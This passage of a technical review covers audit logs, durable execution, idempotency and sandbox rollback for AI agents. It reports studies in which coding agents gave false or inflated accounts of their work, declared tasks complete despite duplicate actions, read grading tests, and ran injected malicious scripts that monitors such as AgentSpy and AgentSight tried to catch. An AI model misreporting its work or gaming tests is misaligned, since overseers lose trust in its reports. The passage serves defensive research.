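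False claims are a more serious problem. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the preceding conversation and tool records. Of these, 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated the agent's success.

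In one case, an agent reported that its change would create missing database tables. It had edited the code, but the new routine discarded every database command because each block began with a comment. The user found out when the same errors returned. A log of the edits would have matched the agent's report, and only running the program could show that the report was wrong.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares each claim with the log, so it is reliable only if the log is. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and scored 93.06% on macro-F1, which weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

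### When the harness is the only writer

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in all of them. This matters because harnesses can lose information unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records looked complete but lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason.

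Careful reading is not enough to find such gaps. When the researchers made one change to each of 115 records, the most accurate AI reader detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the original records. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals.

The researchers had more success with a second record, written outside the harness. It contained all traffic between the harness and the model, and every process started and file changed in the sandbox. They fixed their rules for comparing the two records before testing them on 84 new runs. The comparison revealed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. The check for invented or altered entries raised no false alarms, and the check for omissions also found SWE-agent's missing calls. As stored, the second record took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked.

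Recording both the model traffic and the processes helped. In one experiment, the harness reported a failing test to the model as passed, so the false result also appeared in the model traffic. The test process's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, revealed the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred.

The Managed Agents log is outside the harness, so it survives a harness crash. But the harness still writes to the log through `emitEvent`, so a bug like SWE-agent's could leave a gap in it. This is an inference from Anthropic's description, since Dai and colleagues ran five other harnesses.

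The MCP proxy and the servers that run the model could provide a second record of some of the same events. Anthropic operates both in the hosted service, so it could compare their records with the log, but a customer in a dispute with Anthropic would still depend on Anthropic's records. In *Hearsay*, the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs matched the researchers' record exactly. Customers who opt for zero data retention give up this check.

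Zhao uses the example of a hypothetical document agent at a law or consulting firm to explain what records written by different systems can establish. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log has a valid digital signature and contains three emails, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. For another email, the log contains a confirmation from the agent's chat interface, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval. If that server's records are complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. To confirm the claim, an auditor would need records that could reveal any unapproved email, which the agent's own log cannot provide.

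In November 2026, Anthropic began a private beta of a self-hosted version, which customers can run in their own cloud or on their own premises (Anthropic, *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026). Companies can run the harness and sandboxes and keep the credentials and session history themselves, according to Pogorelec's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026). This gives them more control over their data. It also means that a self-hosting company accused of misusing an agent holds the main log.

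### Actions inside a single command

A tool-level log usually has one entry per command, no matter how much the resulting program does. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a short program to check seven titles in a bibliography. The agent's log contained one action, but the program had connected to an outside database 35 times. A malicious script could likewise steal a private key while the log showed only a single action.

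AgentSpy records *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, start processes or use the network. It applies fixed rules to them, such as an alert when a process reads a private key. The researchers gave an agent tasks whose instructions led to a malicious script, and the agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs. AgentSpy detected 14 of the 18 attacks and raised no alerts in the other 7 runs or in 25 control runs. The four attacks it missed all added a malicious destination to the local git settings. That change was inside the agent's permitted workspace and would do harm only if the agent later pushed code to that destination.

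The recordings also showed unwanted behaviour in runs that passed their tests. Among 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed, the agent did something unrelated to the task in 16 and read the tests used to grade it in six.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that connects system calls with the model's instructions. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the operating system. It reads the decrypted traffic between the agent and the model, then uses timing, shared file names and which process started which to match each response to the processes that follow it. In one test, a hidden instruction led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model identified the attack from those 37. This single demonstration does not provide a rate of missed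 attacks or false alarms.

Neither tool slowed agents much. AgentSight increased running time by an average of 2.9% across three tasks. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown, but with only ten runs per condition, they could have detected only a large one.

In a design like Managed Agents, tracing the sandbox misses calls to MCP tools, which go through the proxy outside the sandbox and take effect on other companies' servers. An auditor would need the proxy's log to see the calls and the outside service's log to see what they changed.

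### Protection against alteration

Most agents write their logs to simple files that malicious tools can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Storing the log outside the sandbox, as Managed Agents does, keeps it away from code written by the model but does not stop someone with access to the log's storage from changing it.

A *hash chain* makes such changes visible. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data produces a different code. Each entry $e_i$ includes the hash of the entry before it, $H(e_{i-1})$. If someone edits entry 7, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 8. The chain can't reveal a change to the final entry, because no later entry stores its hash. It also can't reveal changes made by someone who controls the whole log, because they can recalculate every hash.

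Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore add a combined hash for every batch of 100 entries and publish it on a blockchain, a public record that the log's owner cannot easily rewrite. They tested each kind of change at ten places in a synthetic log of 10,000 events.

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | With batch hashes | With published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
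| Deleted entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two conflicting versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage for a typical event, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheap blockchain. These overheads are therefore a weak reason to leave a log unprotected.

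But these methods protect only what the harness has written. When Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness and made the harness omit a reply or invent a sentence, the chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim their recorder captures every action, and they warn that entries written after an attacker takes over the machine cannot be trusted.

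### The privacy cost of a complete log

In Anthropic's first design, customer data in the container kept engineers from debugging it. In the new design, much of that data is in the log, which includes what the model read and what the tools returned. Anthropic keeps the log until the customer deletes the session. Tokens stored in the vault should stay out of the log, since the harness never handles them. But if an agent opens a file containing a password, the password is recorded in the log as part of the tool result.

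*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log is a high-value target for this reason. Another risk is that people with legitimate access will read content they do not need to see. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends limiting what a log may be used for, who may read it and how long it is kept. These limits matter for Managed Agents because the logs are not used only for auditing. An optional feature called Dreaming reads past sessions to improve the agents' memories.

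Personal data is hard to delete from a log whose protection depends on nobody removing anything. *NovaFabric* (2026) addresses this with redactions that leave the rest of the record verifiable. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the content of events out of the hash chain and encrypt each event with a different key, so an auditor who needs three events can receive only those three keys. Destroying keys makes content unreadable without breaking the chain, but the operator must also destroy or replace the batch key used to derive the individual keys. Whether this satisfies European data protection law depends partly on what the remaining details, such as times and tool names, reveal about a person.

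## LangGraph and Temporal: resuming a task after a crash

Anthropic's Managed Agents can continue a task after the harness crashes because the log survives. Developers who build their own agents can get a similar ability from LangGraph, a framework for building an agent as a set of connected steps, or from Temporal, the system that runs Railway's delayed deletions. Both offer *durable execution*, which means they record completed steps to avoid repeating them after a crash. They save progress in different ways, but either can repeat an action if a crash happens at the wrong moment.

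### How much work saved progress avoids

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$, and any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Let $E_n$ be the average number of attempts needed to finish. The agent needs $E_{n-1}$ attempts to get through the first $n-1$ steps. It then makes one more attempt, and with probability $1-p$ it has to start over:

$$E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + (1-p)\,E_n$$

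Since $E_0 = 0$, this gives

$$E_n = \frac{p^{-n} - 1}{1 - p}$$

If the agent can resume at the failed step, each step takes $1/p$ attempts on average and the whole task takes $n/p$.

| Steps | Chance that a step succeeds | Attempts with restarts | Attempts with resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 25 | 20.4 |
| 200 | 98% | 2,790 | 204 |
| 20 | 95% | 36 | 21 |
| 200 | 95% | 570,000 | 211 |

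Saving progress can determine whether an agent ever finishes a long task, though it makes little difference for a short one. About one in twenty model requests failed in February 2026, according to figures from the monitoring company Datadog cited in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues, 2026). Software can often repeat a failed request automatically, so most of these failures don't require restarting the whole task.

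The calculation assumes that failures are independent and leave no damage, but an outage can make many requests fail in a row, and a failed step may already have written half a file or sent an email. The calculation also assumes that a resumed agent does as well as a fresh one, which isn't always true.

### Checkpoints in LangGraph

In LangGraph, the developer divides the agent into *nodes*, functions that might call the model or send an email. LangGraph saves a checkpoint between steps. According to *Durable execution*, a page in LangChain's documentation for LangGraph, a resumed run restarts from the beginning of the interrupted node, not from the line of code where it stopped. If one node has the model write a message and then emails it, and the run crashes during the sending, LangGraph does both again when the run resumes.

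To prevent this, the developer can wrap each operation in a *task*, whose result LangGraph saves separately. After an interruption, LangGraph is supposed to reuse the results of finished tasks and run only the unfinished ones.

The developer also chooses when LangGraph saves. In the safest mode, it saves each checkpoint before starting the next step. In a faster mode, it saves while the next step is running, with a small risk that a crash loses the checkpoint. The fastest mode saves only when the run ends or pauses, so a crash loses everything since the run began or last paused.

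### Replay in Temporal

Temporal divides a program into a *workflow*, the code that decides what happens next, and *Activities*, the functions that act on the outside world. It records each Activity's result in an event history. After a crash, Temporal normally runs the workflow code again from the beginning. When the code reaches an Activity that has already finished, Temporal supplies the recorded result instead of running it again. After the last recorded event, Activities run as usual.

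This works only if the workflow code is deterministic, meaning that it takes the same steps when it receives the same results. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* gives an example of code that is not. A program draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is at least 50. On the first run it draws 84 and waits. During replay it draws 14, skips the wait and tries to start the next Activity, but the history has a timer at that point. Temporal detects the mismatch and cannot continue the replay.

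A model call in the workflow code would cause the same problem, since the model might return a different tool call during replay. Developers using Temporal therefore have to put model calls in Activities, so that replay reuses the recorded response. The model's output can still vary between calls, because only the workflow code has to be deterministic.

Temporal's *LangGraph integration* runs LangGraph nodes as Activities and replaces LangGraph's durable checkpoints with the event history. A very long run can exceed the history's size limit, and the developer then has to start a new run that carries over the saved results. In the new run, only the first of several identical calls gets its saved result, so an agent that had deliberately made the same call three times could run two of them again.

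### An email sent but not recorded

Suppose an agent sends a customer a confirmation email. The mail service accepts it, and the agent's machine loses power before recording the success.

| | LangGraph | Temporal |
|---|---|---|
| Saved before the crash | A checkpoint from before the email node | The email Activity, listed as scheduled |
| Missing after the crash | The node's result | The Activity's result |
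| How recovery starts | The developer's program runs the graph again under the same identifier | A timeout expires and Temporal retries the Activity |
| What happens next | The node starts again and sends a second email | The Activity starts again and sends a second email |

With Temporal, the customer gets the same email twice, because the text came from an earlier Activity whose result is saved in the history. With LangGraph, the second email may be worded differently if the node that sends it also calls the model.

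Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes this kind of crash and warns that it could lead to a customer being charged twice. An Activity may run several times, and Temporal guarantees only that it "will be observed as completed exactly once". A user asked about the email case on Temporal's forum (andrey, in *Does Temporal Cluster guarantee atomicity of function execution?*), and the reply began with "Yes".

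A better log could not fix this, because the log would look the same if the power had failed just before the email went out. A system that always resends will therefore sometimes send two emails, and one that never resends will sometimes send none. AWS lets developers choose either policy in its durable execution kit, but warns that neither guarantees exactly one execution.

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking the outbox before resending is not always enough to ensure that the customer gets exactly one email. If a request times out and the outbox is empty, the service may never have received the request or may still be processing it, and the agent cannot tell which. To be sure that the email gets sent, the agent must eventually resend it. If the original request then goes through, the customer gets two emails. Waiting before resending solves the problem only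 if the agent knows the longest possible delay, which few services publish.

Li also tested nine models on simulated services. When the action had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. When the original request was still in progress, they repeated the action in 56% of runs. In a test where delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

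The strongest models made fewer duplicates when a service gave them no way to check (13%) than when it did (about 30%). They usually asked a human operator when they couldn't check, but when they could, they trusted an outbox that was not yet up to date. Agents seldom noticed their mistakes. They reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

### Making a repeat harmless

An idempotency key, such as `order-812-confirmation`, solves the email problem if the mail service supports such keys. Li proves that if the service never acts on the same key twice, resending the request with the same key until the service replies performs the action exactly once.

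When Li changed the simulated services so that every non-repeatable action accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The models attached keys in 98% of runs. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first request or changed it on the second. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

The key therefore has to survive the crash. If a LangGraph node generates a random key, it will generate a different one when it restarts, so the developer has to save the key in an earlier checkpoint or derive it from something that stays the same. Temporal recommends combining the identifiers of the workflow run and the Activity, which don't change between retries. The request also has to stay the same, but a model may change it when writing it again.

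*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives a more general rule: a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt never ran, if repeating the action is harmless, or if the service removes duplicates.

### Testing what "resume" means

In the email case, the system repeats an action because it has no record of the first one. It should be able to avoid repeating work it has recorded, but Khan (2026) found in *Resume Means Resume* that some frameworks repeat recorded work too. Khan first defined correct resumption as a contract with six main requirements.

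| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | Continue from the last saved state |
| Effect exactly-once | Don't repeat an action after an interruption or a crash |
| Fork determinism | If someone returns to a saved approval and answers differently, follow the new answer |
| Checkpoint validity | Refuse to save data that breaks the program's own format |
| Consume-once | Use each approval only once |
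| Recovery determinism | Make the same recovery decision whenever the saved record is the same |

A framework that never resumed could satisfy all six by doing nothing, so the contract also requires a run to finish eventually.

Khan wrote the contract in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing how systems behave. A program checked a model design against the six requirements in every state the design could reach, over seven million in the largest version, and found no violation. This shows that a design can satisfy all six together, but doesn't show that any product does. To test products, Khan ran small programs without a language model, interrupted or killed them at chosen points, and counted their actions in a separate record. The tests covered releases available in July 2026.

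| Product | Result |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Repeated recorded work after a crash, ignored a changed answer, saved invalid data without warning, and let several processes use one approval |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated completed work after a restore, although its documentation promises otherwise |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Repeated the code before a pause for human input, as its documentation warns, but passed the other tests |
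| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Passed a narrower set of tests |

LangGraph handled pauses better than crashes. When a run paused for a person's answer, it reused the results of finished tasks. But when Khan killed the process after LangGraph had saved a task's result, a new process ran the task again. So wrapping the email step in a task, as LangChain advises, may not prevent a second email after a crash.

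CrewAI's fault is hard to notice. CrewAI rebuilt its saved state from the initial values, so a counter ended at the correct number even though the first action had run twice. If that action had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice, and an auditor would need the payment company's records to find the second charge.

The faults in LangGraph's approvals weaken human control over the agent. In 80 live runs with two Claude models, a person approved an action, then returned to the checkpoint and gave a different answer. LangGraph reused the first answer every time. In another test, 16 processes tried to resume the same paused task at once, and the approved action ran 16 times in each of ten trials. The approval stays usable while the approved step is running, so a slow payment request gives a second process more time to use it.

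Khan distributes a tool that repairs several of these LangGraph faults. It fixes the last one by making each process claim the approval in a shared database before acting, but the developer has to turn that protection on.

Khan also tested DBOS, a durable execution system that keeps its records in a database. It passed every test, including one in which Khan killed the process after it recorded its first step. But it took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph's checkpoints to respond to an approval. Khan did not test Temporal.

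### When a fresh start does better

A runtime can resume a task correctly and still continue a mistake. If an agent misreads the user's request at step 3, every later checkpoint contains the misreading. Checking the data's format would not catch this, because a mistaken plan can have a valid format.

Even a harmless interruption can make a resumed agent do worse. Panigrahy and colleagues gave the model Qwen3 30B simulated tasks that it normally solved, such as booking travel and managing files. They caused one temporary failure per run, then either restarted the agent from the beginning with its tools reset, or resumed it with its conversation (including a notice of the error) and the current state of its tools.

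| Failure | Correct after restarting | Correct after resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Early, of any kind | 112 of 120 | 91 of 120 |
| Late, in a model call | 56 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Late, an error from a tool | 28 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The gap may exist because the failed step in the conversation misled the model. Damaged data cannot explain it, because the failures left the tools unharmed. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) proves that clean restarts work better if a failed attempt in the conversation makes later errors more likely, but this mostly restates the assumption. Three other models also did worse when they resumed after early failures. OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, for example, completed 29 of 48 runs correctly after resuming and 43 of 48 after restarting.

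Restarting a task wastes more work the later the failure occurs. Panigrahy and colleagues measured the energy used per correct result, including energy spent on failed runs. After early failures, restarting used 22% less energy than resuming, but after late failures, resuming used 24% less than restarting. The best single policy for Qwen3 was to restore both the conversation and the tools to their state when the agent began working on the user's latest message.

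These results come from tasks that the models could already solve, with tools that the researchers could reset. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) studied runs that had failed on their own. Fresh starts from 30 selected points succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. But the researchers chose those points using measured chances of success, which a live system would not have. They estimated that restarting every run at step 10 would have lowered the success rate by 7 percentage points, because it would also have discarded runs that were going to succeed.

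An agent that restarts can keep some of its earlier work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a system that stops coding runs it predicts will fail and starts a new conversation in which the agent can use or reject the old code edits. This worked better than starting with nothing. Written summaries of the failed run worked less well because they tied the model to its earlier approach. *AgentRewind* (2026) also found that restarting with lessons from the failed attempt did not consistently beat continuing. Returning the conversation and the files together to an earlier point worked better than either restarting with lessons or continuing.

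None of these methods can unsend an email. An agent that restarts without a record of the first attempt may send it again, even if its new plan is better. Mraz and colleagues propose giving the new agent a record of what the failed one changed, including any unfinished effects, so it can decide how to proceed. They also want outside services to confirm when a change has taken effect, since a service may accept a request long before carrying it out. They present this as a direction for research and have not tested whether agents can use such a record reliably.

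## Crab and DeltaBox: rolling back the whole sandbox

LangGraph and Temporal save a record of the agent's steps, but a crash or a mistake can also destroy or damage the machine the agent was working on. Undoing file edits may not repair the damage, because agents also install packages, change system settings, start background programs and alter local databases. *In the Age of Agents, It’s Not the Model That Breaks First*, an essay by developers of an agent platform, reports that agents usually break an environment by installing the wrong packages or corrupting system-wide settings, which Git does not track, and almost never by editing code. Crab and DeltaBox, two research systems from 2026, save and restore running programs as well as files.

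### When the conversation and the machine disagree

Suppose an agent is fixing a security flaw in a web application that uses a local database. It starts the database, and the harness saves a checkpoint. The agent then patches the faulty file, and the tests pass. A later step goes wrong, so the user returns to the checkpoint. The result depends on what the checkpoint restores.

| Restored | In the agent's conversation | On the machine | Likely result |
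|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | The patch and the passing tests | The unpatched file | The agent submits the flawed file as tested |
| Conversation only | No patch yet | The patched file | The agent searches for a flaw that is gone |
| Conversation and files, after a crash | A running database | No running database | The agent's next query fails |

*Safe to Resume?* gives an example like the one in the first row and measures how often such conflicts occur. It restored 347 benchmark runs on each of five frameworks, each time from a random checkpoint. Hermes and Cline, two agents that save project files, can restore the files and the conversation to different points. As a result, the files conflicted with the conversation in 240 of Hermes's runs and 249 of Cline's. E2B, a service whose snapshots include the sandbox's files and memory, had no such conflicts.

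Systems avoid giving the model false information in several ways. *AgentRewind* returns the conversation and the environment to the same point, then adds a note on what the agent learned, such as which ideas turned out to be wrong. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the conversation intact and appends a notice that describes the restored state and how earlier attempts from that state ended. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training coding agents, saves the conversation and the disk after every turn and forbids background programs, so everything that must survive from one turn to the next is on the disk. This is simpler, but it rules out tasks that need a server to keep running.

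### How Crab chooses what to save

A runtime could save the whole sandbox after every turn, but copying the memory of running programs is slow when many agents share a machine. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Crab* that 64 simultaneous 1 GB copies took 47 seconds. Most of these saves would also be unnecessary, because more than three quarters of the turns they studied changed nothing that a recovery would need.

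It is hard to tell which turns matter. Shell commands made up 60% of the recorded tool calls, and the text of a command often does not show what it will do. For example, `python script.py` might print a number, rewrite a hundred files or start a server.

Crab therefore watches the operating system. It runs outside the sandbox and passes messages between the agent and the model. Crab checks for changes when the agent sends its next request to the model, because the previous turn's tool calls have finished by then. It uses eBPF, the Linux feature behind AgentSight, to track file operations, and checks which processes are still running and whether their memory has changed. It ignores temporary effects, such as a helper program that has already exited.

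Crab then saves the files, the processes, both or neither. If turn 1 starts a database and writes a settings file, Crab saves both. If turn 2 only edits the application, Crab saves the files again and pairs them with the processes from turn 1. If turn 3 only searches the code, Crab saves nothing because the checkpoint from turn 2 is still valid.

Crab makes these copies while the model is generating its response. If the response arrives first, Crab holds it until the copy is complete, so the agent can't act before its last turn is recoverable. In runs without crashes, at least half the tasks had no delay. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, the delay at the 95th percentile was 3.65% of the task's running time.

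Some agents run inside the sandbox. Their memory changes on every turn, so Crab doesn't monitor the agent's own process. After a crash, such an agent may restart from a state a few turns older than its files. Until the agent catches up, Crab answers its repeated requests with the model's recorded responses and doesn't run the commands again.

Wu and colleagues checked the monitor against 2,063 turns they had labelled by hand. It missed no lasting changes. It wrongly reported a file change in 2.3% of the turns that had none, which results only in an extra copy.

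### The rise from 8% to 100%

In the paper's main result, Crab raised recovery correctness from 8% to 100%. The researchers used Terminal-Bench, which contains varied command-line tasks, and SWE-bench, which contains tasks that involve fixing real software projects. For each agent, they selected 100 tasks that it could solve without interruption and recorded the runs. They then replayed each recording with one crash at a random point. A recovery counted as correct if the finished task passed the benchmark's own check.

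| What survived the crash | Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | iFlow, Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Crab's checkpoints | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 8% is the lowest of three results for a method that restores only the conversation. On SWE-bench, restoring the files as well was enough, because the check depends mainly on the final code and few tasks left programs running. Crab's advantage over restoring just the conversation and files appears on Terminal-Bench, whose checks run inside the sandbox and may need a live server.

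A live model can do better or worse than a replayed recording after the same crash. In a smaller test of 50 tasks, restoring only the conversation succeeded in 6% of replays but in 28% of runs with a live model, presumably because the model could sometimes repair what was missing. When the files were restored too, 48% of replays succeeded, compared with 34% of live runs. The Crab paper suggests that the live model noticed that something was missing and made further changes that took the run off course. The 100% result therefore shows that Crab's copies were good enough for the same commands to work again, but not that a live agent would always finish after a crash.

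Two simpler methods also reached 100% but were slower. Restarting each task from the beginning took up to 1.67 times as long as a run without a crash. Saving the full sandbox after every turn took up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared a machine. Crab stayed within 1.9% of the crash-free time.

### Copy-on-write in DeltaBox

Crab reduces the number of copies, whereas DeltaBox makes each copy smaller. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) designed DeltaBox for agents that search through many possible solutions and return to earlier points dozens of times. In the runs they studied, an average step changed about 12% of the agent's memory and 0.005% of its file data.

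DeltaBox uses *copy-on-write*, in which two versions of data share storage until one changes. Suppose a sandbox contains a 1 MB file of 256 blocks, each 4 KB. At a checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files and puts an empty, writable layer on top, without copying the file. The agent then changes a word in block 7. The new layer gets its own version of block 7 and shares the other 255 blocks with the frozen layer. After ten such edits, each following a new checkpoint, the disk holds the original 1 MB and 40 KB of changed blocks. Full copies would take 11 MB. To undo the last edit, DeltaBox switches back to the frozen layers, in which block 7 has its earlier contents.

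Linux has a layered file system, but its layers can't be changed while programs have files open. To switch layers, the agent's program would have to restart, which took between 0.4 and 17 seconds in the paper's workloads. DeltaBox adds a way to switch layers while the program runs, in about 0.2 milliseconds.

DeltaBox handles memory similarly. Linux can duplicate a running process so that the original and the duplicate share memory until one of them changes it. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate and keeps it as the checkpoint. To roll back, it stops the current process and makes a new duplicate of the frozen one. It also writes the changed memory to disk in the background, in case it later has to discard the frozen process to free memory.

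The researchers compared DeltaBox with two systems that save whole virtual machines, using recorded searches on SWE-bench. The table gives average times in milliseconds.

| System | Checkpoint | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.8 | 1.9, or 9.3 from disk |
| E2B | 1,072 | 425 |
| CubeSandbox | 840 | 644 |

Saving and restoring state took 1 to 2% of the running time with DeltaBox, compared with about 42% with E2B and 46% with CubeSandbox. This is a large gain for a search that keeps backtracking, but an agent that recovers from one crash a day would hardly benefit.

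The comparison also favours DeltaBox because DeltaBox saves less state than a virtual machine does. It does not save files outside the project folder it manages, so a package installed elsewhere would presumably remain after a rollback. The fastest rollback works only if the agent has no other threads or child processes running at the checkpoint. If the agent has started a local database, for example, DeltaBox has to restore from disk.

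### Trying several approaches from one point

Low-overhead rollback lets an agent try several approaches from the same starting point, each in its own copy of the sandbox. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes a software library for this. The library can keep the first successful attempt or the highest-scoring one, or start extra attempts only after a failure. Dong and colleagues point out that its copies cover files but not running programs.

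The evidence that rollback helps agents solve more tasks is mixed. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest gains, for an agent that sets up software projects to run. The agent groups setup commands into blocks, then checks, repairs or rolls back each block as a unit. Its success rate was 85.0% on one benchmark and 70.4% on another, compared with 52.0% and 46.3% for earlier agents. The comparison is between whole agents, so rollback may account for only part of the gain.

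Guo and colleagues tested rollback in games. When the agent's character died, the model could choose an earlier checkpoint and try again, using notes on what had gone wrong. Within 100 steps, the agent scored 15 times as high as one without checkpoints in Mario, and 1.4 times as high in both Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Saving checkpoints without allowing rollback also raised the scores, but by less. The pauses may have helped by changing the games' timing.

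*Returning to Development States* (2026) compared branching with fresh attempts on five Terminal-Bench tasks, with five runs per task and a budget of a million tokens per run for each method. Branching succeeded in 6 of its 25 runs, and fresh attempts succeeded in more. But in a follow-up on one of the tasks, branching rescued 67% of failed runs, while fresh attempts succeeded 38% of the time overall. On another task, branching rescued only 13%. Branching helps when the failed run had already done something useful, which was uncommon in these tasks.

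Branching can also improve training. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) copies the sandbox at points where the model is uncertain, tries several actions from each point and trains the model on the differences in outcome. With equal computing power, two small models trained this way succeeded 3.6 to 6.1 percentage points more often than with standard methods.

Even if rollback does not raise the success rate, it can save time. In one recorded run, an agent that had misconfigured a virtual machine repeatedly failed to stop a program occupying a network port. Wu and colleagues estimate that replacing six clean-up attempts with rollbacks would have shortened the run from 434 to 307 seconds. They calculated this from the recording and did not test it with a live agent.

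### Storage and access

Even small snapshots accumulate. *In the Age of Agents, It's Not the Model That Breaks First* found that automatic saving could produce hundreds of snapshots a day. It describes keeping all recent snapshots, thinning out older ones and never deleting the points where attempts branched, because keeping only the newest could delete the last good state. DeltaBox's frozen processes also occupy memory, and without a limit its memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints.

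Many companies also run agents in restricted containers, where the methods used for full snapshots are unavailable because they need administrator rights or a particular file system. The version of the system built for these containers restores only files, on the assumption that an agent will usually read them again through its tools after a rollback. This assumption fails if a background program still holds the contents from before the rollback in memory.

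### Open connections and captured secrets

A snapshot contains only the sandbox's end of a network connection. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which restores sandboxes with running browsers, closes existing connections during the restore so that each copy can open its own. DeltaBox keeps connections to the model in a separate program that it does not roll back. This works for model requests, which the agent can send again, but the outcome of an unfinished transaction on a remote database also depends on the remote server.

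Secrets are easier to overlook, because if an agent deletes a file containing a password, the password stays in every earlier snapshot that included the file. The documentation for Crabbox, a tool for running commands on rented machines, warns that its checkpoints may contain credentials, logs and caches. Users cannot delete the checkpoints it stores with the cloud provider Cloudflare. These expire 30 days after they are created or last restored, so the documentation advises replacing any credentials they may have captured.

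### Restoring a compromise

A checkpoint also preserves damage that nobody has noticed. If an attacker's program was already running when the runtime saved the sandbox, a full restore starts it again. Saving more of the sandbox's state makes this more likely, since a snapshot of only the files would leave out a malicious program that existed only in memory.

*Safe to Resume?* demonstrated a related problem with Hermes. The agent removed malicious code from a project, and a security scan then found the project clean. A later rollback restored the malicious code but left the scan result in the agent's records, so the agent released the infected project. The scan and the checkpoint were genuine, but the scan result no longer applied to the restored files. A runtime can prevent this by cancelling earlier test and scan results whenever it restores older files.

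### Outside the sandbox

Crab and DeltaBox do not reverse changes on other companies' servers, so a restored agent may repeat an action outside the sandbox. *ACRFence* addresses this problem. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that authorises payment for a school's laptop, returns to an earlier checkpoint to compare another supplier, and could then order a second laptop.

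Planarian can undo some changes outside the sandbox. Before an agent alters rows in a remote database, Planarian saves their original values. On rollback, it restores them, starting with the latest change. It blocks any request that it can't reverse. In 50 database tasks, these steps and the sandbox snapshots together added 3% to the running time. The method assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a colleague edits a row after the agent does, restoring the old value could erase that edit. Planarian would therefore suit a test database better than the live customer databases in the PocketOS and Replit incidents.

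### Throwing the sandbox away

A simpler policy is to delete the sandbox after every task and start the next one from a clean image. This removes malicious programs, leaked passwords and broken packages from the sandbox, even undetected ones, but also installed software, cached downloads and unfinished work. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, contrasts this with Sprites, a service from the cloud company Fly.io that keeps each sandbox and offers unlimited checkpoints. Sprites gives developers more ways to recover, but throwaway containers are simpler.

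Developers can combine the two. DeltaBox can save a checkpoint before tests run and restore it afterwards, which removes the tests' temporary files but keeps the agent's earlier work. An operator can also take one snapshot after installing the necessary software but before the agent reads any outside material. Every task starts from that snapshot, and the operator deletes the sandbox when the task ends. This keeps the software installed and removes anything left by earlier tasks, but a malicious package in the snapshot would return every time.

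Deleting the sandbox doesn't remove anything that has already left it. A coding agent usually saves its work by pushing it to a shared repository. If an attacker tricks the agent into adding malicious code, the agent pushes that too, and the next clean sandbox downloads it with the rest of the project.

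## ACRFence: when a rollback repeats a payment

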